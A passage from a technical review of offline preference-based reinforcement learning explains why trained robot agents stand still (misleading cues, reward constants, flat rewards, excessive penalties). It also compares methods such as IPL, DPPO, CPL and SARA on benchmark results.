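Each of these methods gives up some possible improvement over the recorded behaviour. UA-PbRL improved the worst outcomes but lowered the average return by about 82 points in the ant task and 91 in the swimmer task. This may be worthwhile for a real robot that could break. Setting η_max to zero in DTR gives a plain Decision Transformer, which averaged 15 points less than DTR on locomotion. Not stitching trajectories together avoids false improvements, but it also rules out the real ones that made offline reinforcement learning more attractive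 than imitation.

The worst-case rule can miss the better action even in the example that Zhu and colleagues use to support it. With 100 comparisons of actions 1 and 2 instead of 10,000, action 4's worst case is about −0.2, so the rule selects action 3. It selects action 4 only once there are roughly 900 comparisons.

The choice of reference can reduce the reward by much more. The worst cases in the table are relative to action 3, whose features are all zero. Zhu and colleagues recommend, as a heuristic, using the most common features in the data as the reference, here action 1 or action 2. Relative to action 2, action 1 has a worst case of 0.07, while actions 3 and 4 have worst cases below −1 because only one answer links them to action 2. The rule therefore picks action 1. This satisfies the guarantee, since action 1 is slightly better than the reference, but action 1 is worth a full point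 less than action 4.

The cautious rule would make the same choice if action 3 had won the single comparison, as it does 73 percent of the time. Maximum likelihood would then have found action 4. Averaged over both outcomes, maximum likelihood loses about 0.27 in this example and the cautious rule loses 1.0. One comparison is too little evidence to change the cautious rule's choice, so the policy stays close to the recorded data. A few more comparisons between actions 2 and 3 would improve the policy more than another 10,000 between actions 1 and 2.

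## Why a trained agent stands still

A cautious policy stays close to the recorded behaviour unless the comparisons provide enough evidence that other behaviour is better. If much of the recorded behaviour is standing, the robot may not move at all. This may be why An and colleagues' hopper stood still after training on 200 comparisons. But three other faults can produce the same result, and each needs a different remedy.

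Published reports of idle policies in fully offline preference learning are rare, and the hopper is the clearest one. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring settings:

| Cause | Closest observation |
|---|---|
| The reward depends on a cue that accompanies stopping | Failed runs in small grid worlds, with live policy training |
| An arbitrary constant in the reward makes long trajectories look better | A collapse in a grid world with human comparisons, and biases in imitation learning |
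| The reward is nearly flat, and pessimism favours well-recorded standing | None (derived only) |
| A learned penalty outweighs the reward for reaching the goal | A real robot arm, with a reward learned from demonstrations |

For fully offline preference learning, all four explanations are derived from how the methods work.

### A cue that accompanies stopping

Chen and colleagues built Confusing Minigrid, a set of six grid-world tasks with deliberately misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stays in one cell. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with calm water, so calm water predicts success in good recordings. But the water calms wherever the agent stops, so a network that rewards calm water will also give a high reward to an agent that never moves.

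The three tasks with the glass are Empty (a bare room), Dynamic Obstacles (obstacles appear at random) and Lava (the agent has to cross a row of lava through a gap, and standing in lava subtracts 1 from the reward). The other three have cues that hold in 90 percent of training layouts but not at test time: the goal's position in Lava-Position, the wall with the right door in Go to Door, and the colour of the key in Fetch. These cues can lead an agent to the wrong place, but they give it no particular reason to stop.

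The recordings come from a nearly random policy, an expert policy and one of intermediate skill. Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring recordings to 10 percent of the data because real teams avoid recording costly failures. This limit leaves few examples of calm water away from the goal.

Their remedy, IMPEC, spends part of the budget on ordinary random comparisons and the rest on building a ranked chain, much like Choi and colleagues' lists. It differs in how it picks and places each recording:

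1. Train a Bayesian reward network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each.
2. Choose the recording whose position in the chain would reduce the uncertainty about the weights the most.
3. Use the network's prediction, plus or minus one standard deviation, to guess where the recording belongs. Ask a person to compare it with the recordings at both ends of that range, and continue until its place is clear.
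4. Derive a label for the new recording against every other one in the chain, then retrain the network.

Each method had 300 answers per task, or 600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door. Chen and colleagues then froze the reward and trained the policy for 500,000 steps of live trials. The table gives the average environment return and standard deviation over five runs. "Information gain" selects individual pairs without building a chain. The p-values compare IMPEC with random pairs.

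| Task | Random pairs | Information gain | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

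The standard deviations in the first three rows are large because runs either worked or failed completely. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to rewards that had picked up the misleading goal. They report returns, not how long the agents stood still, so the idling is inferred from the cue. In Lava, if successful runs score about 18, a standard deviation of 12.8 around a mean of 8.7 requires at least one negative return, so at least one agent probably stopped in the lava, where the water is just as calm.

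The evidence for IMPEC is weak. Only Lava-Position has a p-value below 0.05, and that task has no glass of water. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and random pairs failed six times, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082). Like Choi and colleagues' lists, the chain is also vulnerable to wrong answers. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low and list this sensitivity as a limitation.

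More comparisons helped, but some runs still failed with 900 random comparisons, and it took 1500 to make the results as consistent as IMPEC's with 300 answers. A larger random sample includes more recordings in which the agent stops in the wrong place. A team that suspects such a cue could get those examples with fewer comparisons by deliberately pairing clips of an agent stopped away from the goal with clips of an agent making progress.

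A pessimistic offline agent would be less prone to this fault than the live agents were. If the recorded agents stop only at the goal, a policy restricted to the recorded behavior can stop only there too. The risk is greatest when the recordings contain many stops away from the goal but the comparisons include few of them.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a related failure in live training, using a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. The environment reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but the learned reward was positive for every step into a tomato cell, so the policy stayed in a single cell. An input that records which tomatoes already have water would let the reward network distinguish first visits from repeat visits.

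### A constant that comparisons cannot determine

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes no prediction about segments of equal length, but it does change a policy's return:

new expected return = old expected return + c × expected trajectory length.

A positive constant therefore favours long trajectories and a negative one favours short ones. Suppose a learned reward gives a hopper 0.6 per step for hopping, 0.4 for standing and 0.2 for toppling over. The hopping policy falls after 300 steps, the standing policy lasts for all 1000, and toppling takes ten steps. The returns are:

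| Constant added | Hopping | Standing | Toppling | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 400 | 2 | standing |
| −0.5 | 30 | −100 | −3 | hopping |
| −0.7 | −30 | −300 | −5 | toppling |

All three reward functions fit every equal-length comparison equally well, and hopping has the highest reward per step in each. Hopping earns more total reward than standing once the constant added to each step's reward falls below about −0.31. If the constant is so low that every step has a negative reward, the agent maximizes its total reward by ending the trajectory quickly.

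Discounting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With no constant and a discount factor of 0.99, hopping is worth 57 at the start and standing is worth 40. But once the fall is less than about 110 steps away, standing is worth more, so an agent that could foresee the fall would hop for a while and then stop.

A learned reward that favours standing can be correct. Under the environment reward, ignoring the torque penalty, a hopper that travels at two metres per second and falls after 300 steps earns 900, while one that stands for 1000 steps earns 1000. If the recordings contain no sustained hopping, standing may be the best policy available.

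*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) derives the effect of the constant and also observes it in an experiment with human answers. The agent makes deliveries on a grid, where it earns 50 at the destination, loses 50 if it runs into a sheep, and usually loses 1 or 2 per move. People compared three-step segments, and the researchers fitted a reward to their answers with the usual model, which compares segments by their summed rewards. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the best policy scores 1, the policy trained on 1437 comparisons scored −12.7.

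Knox and colleagues don't describe what this policy did. A collision with a sheep subtracts only 50 from the score and ends the task, so it can't explain a score so far below random. The agent probably kept going indefinitely, losing points with every move. A learned reward with too high a constant would encourage this behavior.

The researchers fixed this by adding comparisons in which one segment ends early. They filled the rest of that segment with dummy steps whose reward they set to zero. If segment A ends after one step and segment B continues for all three, adding a constant c to the reward of every real step raises A's total by c and B's by 3c. This changes the predicted preference, so people's answers provide information about the constant. With these pairs included, the same model reached near-optimal returns on each of ten subsets of about 180 comparisons. Removing only these pairs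 from the full dataset brought the score back to −12.7.

The fix assumes that people assign zero value to the time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues point out that this may be wrong if finishing early frees the agent for other useful work. The assumption seems reasonable for a fallen hopper, but the public hopper labels compare segments that are all 100 steps long, so they contain no information about the constant.

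*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) provides some further support for dummy steps. It fits a function that should assign zero to the best action in every state, and including the dummy steps moved those values closer to zero across 30 small tasks. The constant matters only when an algorithm adds up the learned values over a trajectory, because an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state behaves the same with any constant.

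Normalising the learned rewards to a mean of zero, as many studies do, implicitly adds a constant to every reward. If half the recorded steps are hopping and half are standing, the mean in the example is 0.5, and subtracting it happens to produce the right order. In general, though, normalisation gives every below-average step a negative reward, so an agent that can only do worse than average from its current position gains by falling over.

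Imitation learning has a similar problem for a different reason. Some methods train a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the agent's and use the logarithm of its output, a probability, as the reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that this reward is always negative, so the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can. Reward formulas that are always positive bias the agent towards survival instead. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) corrects both biases by learning a separate reward for the state after the episode ends, which it marks with an extra input. This works less well when a task can end in several ways, because the agent may treat all endings alike.

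People who rate behaviour directly can also create a positive bias. According to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), they give more praise than criticism, and in one Tetris experiment 17 percent of participants kept praising an agent that played terribly. Too much praise can make an agent repeat a loop of positive rewards and never reach the goal. Comparing two behaviours doesn't set a zero point for reward, so generous labellers can't cause this problem, but a badly chosen reward constant can.

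### Why fixed-length episodes help

If every trajectory has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't change how the policies rank. Halfcheetah trajectories all have the same length, so if a halfcheetah agent stands still, something other than the constant must be the cause.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, but they gave a different reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls hints that falling is bad, even when the reward is hidden, and they wanted human answers to be the only guidance. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons.

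The documentation for imitation, a software library for reward and imitation learning, shows how strong this hint can be. In two common test tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill, a reward network only has to get the sign of the reward right. An algorithm whose rewards happen to be positive will balance the pole well without learning anything else. The library therefore raises an error by default when a user tries to learn a reward from comparisons on a task whose episodes vary in length. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of three-state tasks that expose a bias towards ending or prolonging episodes.

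A team with only offline data can't extend a recording past the point where it stopped. It can either add the zero-reward dummy steps to the comparisons or delete the falls from the data, which Li and colleagues did before training on wrong rewards. Deleting the falls stops the policy from learning to end episodes early, but it can make IQL and CQL perform much worse.

### A flat reward and well-recorded standing

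Fitted rewards often differ very little between good and bad behaviour, while pessimism subtracts more from behaviour that is rare in the data. If standing is common and hopping is rare, the extra penalty on hopping can be larger than its advantage in reward, and the agent then learns to stand still.

Suppose the reward network assigns 0.51 per step to hopping and 0.50 to standing, and the penalty is 1/√n for a transition that appears n times in the dataset. Standing transitions appear 10,000 times, for a penalty of 0.01, and hopping transitions 400 times, for a penalty of 0.05. After the penalties, standing is worth 0.49 per step and hopping 0.46, so the agent stands. If the network had assigned hopping a reward of 0.70, hopping would have been worth 0.65 after the penalty, and the agent would have hopped.

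This explanation is an inference that no experiment has tested directly. The closest result comes from Li and colleagues' PSPI agent, which kept the hopper upright but scored only about as much as standing in place would. However, it trained on the negated environment reward, which penalises forward movement, so its reward was wrong rather than flat.

Experiments with a constant reward show how much the outcome then depends on the recordings. Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, used an AI model that interprets images to compare pairs of pictures, fitted a reward to its answers and trained a policy with IQL. They also tried a constant reward, and labels from the environment reward with half of them flipped at random, which leaves no information. These are the success rates in percent for opening a drawer,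 averaged over three runs:

| Recordings | Environment reward | Model's comparisons | Constant reward | Half the labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 99 | 91 | 19 | 51 |
| medium | 95 | 85 | 84 | 16 |
| expert | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

With a constant reward, the agent did well when the recordings showed competent behaviour and badly when they showed random movement. On the medium recordings, it did far worse with a reward fitted to meaningless labels than with a constant one, so the fitted reward evidently varied in misleading ways. If a constant reward beats the learned reward, the learned reward is probably misleading the agent, and flatness isn't the main problem.

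Venkataraman and colleagues also trained a real robot to pull a sleeve up an arm, using 485 recorded attempts and 4000 comparisons from an AI model. On an arm unlike those in the recordings, the robot covered 83 percent of the arm on average, while a policy that imitated the recordings covered 32 percent and often got the garment stuck on the forearm. The researchers list several failures of their method, and although idling isn't among them, one could plausibly cause it. Early in an attempt, progress was too slight for the AI model to judge reliably, which could leave the reward flat when the robot has to start moving.

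The constant in the reward can make pessimism stronger even when trajectories have a fixed length. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.5 to every reward raises every true value by up to 50. A value network that starts near zero learns these higher values for recorded actions but not necessarily for untried ones, which then look worse. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) deliberately uses a positive constant to make offline training more conservative. When most of the recordings show a robot standing, this effect would make the trained agent more likely to stand still.

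To get the agent moving, a team can increase the useful differences in reward or reduce the advantage of standing still. Adding comparisons between standing and moving clips addresses the cause most directly. Scaling up the rewards makes the pessimism penalty relatively smaller but also magnifies errors in the learned rewards. The team can also remove some of the idle recordings or weaken the pessimism, though weakening it makes the agent more likely to overestimate untried actions.

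### A penalty that outweighs the goal

The reward for the spinning arm gave too much weight to speed. A reward network can also learn too large a penalty on effort, and then the best policy under the learned reward is to do nothing.

The labellers of the public hopper data had instructions to prefer hoppers that travel far using little energy. Suppose the reward is a × speed − b × effort, with a and b positive. In one comparison, the labeller prefers a hopper moving at 2.0 with an effort of 1.0 to one moving at 2.1 with an effort of 1.4. This preference requires b to be more than a/4 but sets no upper limit on b. The preferred hop has a reward of 2a − b, and standing still has a reward of zero, so standing still is better if b is more than 2a. More comparisons between similar hops may never rule this out, but a single comparison in which the labeller prefers this hop to standing still would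 require b to be less than 2a.

Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their simulated robot tasks because people can't see torques in a video. Leaving torques out of the reward network's inputs would also prevent the network from penalising them directly, although it could still penalise joint speed.

The best observed case involves a real Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with one arm. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), 15 people taught it to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. With a reward learned from five demonstrations, the robot in many cases didn't try to reach the goal. In several of these cases, the reward gave too much weight to avoiding the block. In one test, the block was closer to the robot than in training, so the penalty for approaching it outweighed the reward for reaching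 the goal.

A second version, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons, had this problem much less. The case therefore shows that an excessive penalty can immobilise a real robot, but not that comparisons tend to produce such a penalty. The researchers trained the policies through live trials in a simulator, so missing data can't explain why the robot stood still.

Christiano and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The reward covered only part of the task, so they kept collecting comparisons during training. An offline team would have to include clips of scoring from the beginning.

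### Telling the causes apart

Before retraining anything, a team can start to narrow down the cause by running the learned reward over recorded clips of standing and of good movement, and comparing the average reward per step.

If standing scores clearly higher than moving, the likely cause is a misleading cue or an excessive penalty. Changing one input at a time can show which. If replacing the calm water with rippling water lowers the reward for a standing clip, the network depends on the cue. If lowering the torques raises the reward for a moving clip sharply, the penalty is the more likely fault. These edited clips may be unlike anything in the training data, so real recordings that differ mainly in that one input are better evidence where they exist.

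If movement scores higher per step but standing has the higher total over whole trajectories, the constant added to each step's reward may be the cause. The team can recompute the recorded trajectories' totals with several different constants and check whether the order changes. Retraining with a different constant is a less reliable test, because the constant also affects how conservative the algorithm is.

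If the two averages are nearly equal, and differ by less than separately trained reward networks differ from one another, the reward is probably too flat. The team can then train the same algorithm with a reward of zero to see what the recordings and pessimism produce on their own. If that agent also stands still, and the original agent starts moving when the team weakens the pessimism, the two results together support the flat-reward explanation.

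Sometimes the agent stands still even though movement scores well by all these measures. This may be because the recordings never show a robot starting to move from rest. If each robot either moves or stands for its whole recording, the data contain no such transition, and changing the reward won't add one.

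## Methods that avoid fitting a per-step reward to pairs

An undetermined constant, a nearly flat reward and misplaced credit have a common origin. People judge whole segments, and the reward network has to turn each judgement into numbers for single steps. Some researchers therefore drop the reward network or change what it learns from:

| Method | What the comparisons train | Failure it targets |
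|---|---|---|
| Inverse Preference Learning | a value function | reward errors that carry over into the values |
| DPPO, contrastive preference learning, OPPO | the policy, or a vector that steers it | misplaced credit and unreliable value estimates |
| SARA | an encoder that separates preferred segments from the rest as groups | flipped labels |
| FB-PbRL | a short task vector, on top of features learned without labels | too few labels |

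### A value function in place of a reward

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the definition of an action's value, Q(s, a), as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging the definition gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state),

where γ is the discount factor. If an action is worth 10, the next state is worth 9 and γ is 0.99, the action's reward must be 10 − 8.91 = 1.09. For a fixed policy, each value function implies exactly one reward function, so a separate reward network is redundant. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts Q until it predicts the answers. Between these adjustments, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy.

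IPL still gives every step an implicit reward, so the comparisons leave the same constant undetermined. That constant changes Q, and training may never converge. Hejna and Sadigh fix this with a penalty on the squared rewards, which selects the reward with an average of zero among those that differ only by a constant. The labeller's preferences don't affect that choice, so on a task that can end early, the selected reward may still favour standing still or falling over.

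Hejna and Sadigh report that, on human labels, IPL was competitive with larger transformer-based reward models and varied less between runs. But in a later comparison by Bai and colleagues, STAR and DTR both scored well above IPL on average.

### Moving the policy towards preferred segments

DPPO, the method of An and colleagues, has neither a reward nor a value function. It measures the distance between a policy and a segment as the average gap between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. If d⁺ is the distance to the preferred segment and d⁻ the distance to the other one, training maximises

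log [exp(−d⁺) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−λd⁻))].

With λ = 1, only the difference between the distances counts. A policy at distances of 0.2 from the preferred segment and 0.6 from the unpreferred one gets the same fraction as a policy at 1.2 and 1.6, although the second policy resembles neither segment. With λ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.52 for the first policy and 0.40 for the second, so training favors staying near the recordings. At λ = 0, the unpreferred segment would have no effect, and the policy would only learn to imitate the preferred segments.

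An and colleagues use the unlabelled recordings by first training a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer. The network scores each segment as a whole, so it doesn't have to divide credit among steps. They found that its predictions could vary sharply between segments that overlap almost completely, so they added a penalty that pulls the predicted preference between such segments towards 50 percent. The network then labels random pairs from the full dataset, and the policy trains on those labels. A 51 percent prediction is treated as a definite preference, so it carries as much weight as a confident one.

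The baseline was Preference Transformer followed by IQL. These are the normalised scores with human labels, as averages and standard deviations over five runs:

| Dataset | IQL, environment reward | Preference Transformer and IQL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 100.5 ± 1.4 | 59.7 ± 25.8 | 73.2 ± 4.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 84.1 ± 24.1 | 67.8 ± 32.3 | 107.2 ± 5.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 74.8 ± 3.4 | 43.3 ± 39.8 | 50.9 ± 5.1 |
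| walker2d-medium-expert | 107.5 ± 4.4 | 109.8 ± 0.4 | 108.6 ± 0.1 |
| pen-human | 53.8 ± 36.9 | 53.0 ± 31.7 | 76.3 ± 14.4 |
| pen-cloned | 51.3 ± 37.1 | 42.9 ± 24.4 | 75.1 ± 7.7 |
| kitchen-mixed | 50.6 ± 6.2 | 48.0 ± 11.9 | 52.5 ± 3.1 |
| kitchen-partial | 58.8 ± 6.5 | 40.2 ± 12.3 | 49.4 ± 5.7 |

The baseline, whose hopper stood still after 200 comparisons, also had widely varying results on the hopper datasets, while DPPO's were much steadier. Because of the baseline's variation, DPPO's lead of 13.5 points on hopper-medium-replay is only slightly larger than the standard error of that difference, about 12. DPPO's lead on hopper-medium-expert is clearer.

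On the pen datasets, DPPO outperformed even a baseline trained on the environment reward. An and colleagues suspect that value learning works poorly with the robot hand's 24-dimensional actions. A weak baseline may also explain the result, since IQL trained on the environment reward scored 78.5 and 83.4 on the same datasets in Gao and colleagues' code, slightly higher than DPPO.

On the kitchen tasks, most of DPPO's advantage comes from the penalty on overlapping clips. When An and colleagues added this penalty to the baseline, the baseline's average rose from 44.1 to 49.4, compared with 51.0 for DPPO. On the pen tasks, the baseline's average rose only from 48.0 to 51.8, compared with 75.7 for DPPO.

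### Judging by regret instead of reward

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) questions the Bradley–Terry model's use of summed rewards. Suppose an agent earns a reward only at a goal, and neither of two clips reaches it. Both clips have the same total reward, yet a person would prefer the one that moves towards the goal. The paper instead assumes that people compare *regret*, which measures how much worse each action is than what the best policy would do.

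Contrastive preference learning (CPL) then uses a result from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness in the policy. In that setting, an action's *advantage*, the negative of its regret, is proportional to the log-probability that the best policy gives it. The log-probabilities can therefore take the place of rewards in the comparison formula. Leaving out the discount, the loss for one answer is

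−log [exp(αL⁺) / (exp(αL⁺) + exp(αL⁻))],

where L⁺ is the sum of the policy's log-probabilities for the actions in the preferred segment, L⁻ is the same sum for the other segment, and α sets the scale. CPL trains the policy directly on this loss, as in ordinary supervised learning.

This removes the undetermined constant, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they can't all be raised at once. But with limited data, many policies fit the preferences equally well. Suppose each segment has three steps and α is 1. One policy gives each preferred action a probability of 0.5 and each action in the other segment a probability of 0.2. A second policy gives them 0.05 and 0.02, and puts nearly all its probability on actions that aren't in the dataset. Both policies have a loss of 0.06.

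Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues break the tie by multiplying L⁻ by λ, which they take from DPPO. With λ = 0.5, the first policy's loss is 0.54 and the second's is 3.16. The added λ therefore provides the protection against untried actions that pessimism provides in the usual approach.

The main CPL experiments used Meta-World robot-arm tasks. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat a plain reward network followed by IQL on five of six tasks with numerical inputs, and did about as well on most tasks with image inputs. It had about a quarter as many parameters and trained 1.6 times as fast. But a script wrote the labels according to regret, estimated from an expert policy, so the labels fit exactly what CPL assumes about human judgment. The researchers argue that such labels should help the baseline too.

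For the public human labels, they first trained a segment predictor like the one in DPPO and used it to label the rest of the data:

| Dataset | Plain network and IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 60.2 ± 20.6 | 78.9 ± 10.3 | 72.4 ± 3.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 88.6 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 6.8 | 109.1 ± 0.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 71.6 ± 5.9 | 76.6 ± 3.2 | 48.3 ± 3.7 |
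| walker2d-medium-expert | 99.9 ± 6.2 | 110.2 ± 0.8 | 109.2 ± 0.2 |

### The poor result on walker replay data

CPL scores 48.3 on walker2d-medium-replay, far below both reward-based methods. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues learned from the people responsible for the labels that one person had produced them by following predetermined rules, and they suggest that these labels may not reflect regret.

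The labeller may have contributed to the poor result, but a limit on what imitation can achieve fits more of the evidence. DPPO doesn't assume that preferences reflect regret, and it scored 50.9 on the same recordings, although An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 labels. Decision Transformer, which also relies on imitation, did about as badly on those recordings when Tu and colleagues tested it with crowd workers' labels, and it scored well below IQL and DTR.

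The same three imitation-based methods all scored above 107 on hopper-medium-expert, where half of the data comes from an expert and a policy can do well by copying the best segments. Replay data contains behavior at many levels of skill, and outperforming that behavior requires combining good parts of different trajectories. DPPO and CPL evaluate actions by the outcome of a segment and have no value function to carry information from one segment to the next.

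Offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO) also relies on imitation. Yang, Hsu and colleagues, and Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, describe it as combining an encoder that turns each trajectory into a short vector with a Decision Transformer that reproduces behaviour matching a given vector. OPPO uses the comparisons to find one more vector, which should lie closer to the vectors of preferred trajectories than to those of the others. The user gives this vector to the Decision Transformer in place of a target return. Flow to Better instead uses the comparisons to guide a diffusion model, which generates new trajectories of the preferred kind.

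### Rewarding similarity to the preferred group

Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, keeps a reward for every step but doesn't fit it to pairs. It works as follows:

1. Split up the pairs. Put every winner in a preferred set and every loser in a non-preferred set. Put both segments of a tie in both sets.
2. Turn each segment into a vector with a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate the steps of a sequence to one another.
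3. Divide each set at random into two subsets, and let a second transformer turn each subset into a single vector.
4. Train both transformers to make the two preferred vectors similar to each other and different from the two non-preferred ones. Draw new subsets in every round of training.
5. Encode all the preferred segments together. The result, z*, stays fixed from then on.
6. For each step of a recorded trajectory, encode everything up to that step. The reward is the cosine similarity between this vector and z*, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

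Let p₁ and p₂ be the two preferred vectors and n₁ and n₂ the two non-preferred ones. The loss for p₁ in step 4 is

−log [exp(cos(p₁, p₂)/τ) / (exp(cos(p₁, p₂)/τ) + exp(cos(p₁, n₁)/τ) + exp(cos(p₁, n₂)/τ))],

with τ = 0.1. If p₁ has a similarity of 0.8 to p₂, 0.5 to n₁ and 0.3 to n₂, the loss is 0.05. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is 1.10. The total loss averages the same expression over all four vectors.

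A wrong label puts a bad segment among the preferred ones, where it has little in common with most of the others. In the Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, a wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large gradient in the wrong direction. Rajaram and colleagues support their explanation with a plot of the encoded hopper segments, in which several segments that people preferred despite a low environment reward lie far from z*.

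SARA also discards useful information, since a poor segment that beat a worse one counts as much as an excellent segment. With random pairs and perfect answers, the average winner would rank at the 67th percentile of all segments and the average loser at the 33rd. Flipping 20 percent of the answers moves these averages to 60 and 40, and flipping 40 percent moves them to 53 and 47, which leaves little difference between the two groups.

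### Results with flipped labels

Rajaram and colleagues took human labels for six datasets and flipped 0, 10, 20 or 40 percent of the answers that weren't ties. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, DPPO, and a version of Preference Transformer that filters out suspect labels. The filter drops the pairs with the highest loss at each training step, up to 30 percent of them. All methods except DPPO used IQL to train the policy. The scores are averages over eight runs, and the last four rows average all six datasets:

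| Dataset | Flipped | Preference Transformer | With filter | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 0% | 74.5 | 80.2 | 69.0 | 84.7 |
| | 10% | 86.3 | 77.1 | 70.8 | 83.7 |
| | 20% | 49.8 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 82.9 |
| | 40% | 58.7 | 53.9 | 32.5 | 65.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 0% | 89.6 | 71.3 | 108.1 | 80.5 |
| | 10% | 78.5 | 80.7 | 100.3 | 85.0 |
| | 20% | 68.1 | 79.0 | 28.9 | 85.2 |
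| | 40% | 53.1 | 70.0 | 55.1 | 83.4 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 0% | 74.4 | 75.7 | 47.2 | 78.2 |
| | 10% | 74.6 | 64.4 | 47.2 | 78.2 |
| | 20% | 71.7 | 74.4 | 41.0 | 76.3 |
| | 40% | 61.5 | 67.9 | 28.1 | 68.3 |
| Average | 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| | 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| | 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| | 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

When up to 10 percent of the preference labels are flipped, SARA's average score is only about a point higher than Preference Transformer's. At 20 percent, SARA's average barely changes, while Preference Transformer's falls by about 10 points and DPPO's by about 14. At 40 percent, every method does worse, and SARA has the lowest score on kitchen-mixed.

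Some of the changes between rows are too erratic for label noise to explain. Preference Transformer improved by 12 points on hopper-medium-replay when 10 percent of its labels were flipped. DPPO scored 28.9 on hopper-medium-expert with 20 percent of labels flipped and 55.1 with 40 percent. SARA's scores can also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 48 on hopper-medium-expert when no labels were flipped.

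Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's advantage over each baseline is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Their test treats the 24 combinations of dataset and flip rate as independent, but the four results for each dataset share the same recordings and original labels, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The learned rewards also give reason to doubt the benchmark. SARA's rewards generally match the environment reward better than Preference Transformer's do. On walker2d-medium-expert, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.50 with no labels flipped, and 0.51 and −0.14 with 40 percent flipped. But on hopper-medium-expert with no labels flipped, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09 with the environment reward, and the policy still scored 89.6, higher than the 80.8 IQL scored with the environment reward itself. On walker2d-medium-expert, every method scored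 between 108 and 110 with up to 20 percent of labels flipped, and IQL had scored 106 with a reward of zero. The two replay datasets are therefore more informative about robustness than the medium-expert ones.

To test whether the groups matter, Rajaram and colleagues encoded the segments one by one and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the encodings. With 20 percent of answers flipped, this version scored 64 on hopper-medium-replay and 57 on walker2d-medium-replay, while SARA scored 83 and 76. On the two medium-expert datasets, it did about as well as SARA.

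The test added errors only by flipping labels at random, which affected clear pairs as often as close ones. People make more mistakes on close pairs, where swapping two similar segments hardly changes either group, so ordinary inconsistency might do less damage than the test suggests. A labeller who consistently favours the wrong behaviour would do more damage, because segments showing that behaviour would form the majority that z* represents.

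### Features learned before any labels

Most of the human-label results so far come from D4RL, where the survival instinct can give a policy a good score even when its reward is wrong. To avoid this, Yang, Hsu and colleagues ran their main experiments on recordings of an agent that had no task and explored by seeking out unfamiliar states. Their method, FB-PbRL, presented at ICML in 2026, does most of its learning before it uses any comparisons.

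For each action a in state s, the method first estimates how often the agent will later visit each state s′. It gives less weight to visits further in the future and divides the result by how common s′ is in the recordings. The action's value is the average, over the states in the recordings, of this estimate multiplied by the state's reward. The estimates depend on the policy but not directly on the reward, so the method can learn them from the recordings alone.

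A table of visits between all pairs of states would be far too large, so the *forward-backward* factorisation approximates it with two networks that each output a list of 50 or 100 numbers:

visits from (s, a) to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

The forward network F describes where an action leads, and the backward network B describes the state reached. The vector z describes the task, and is the average of r(s)B(s) over the recordings. It follows that

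Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z,

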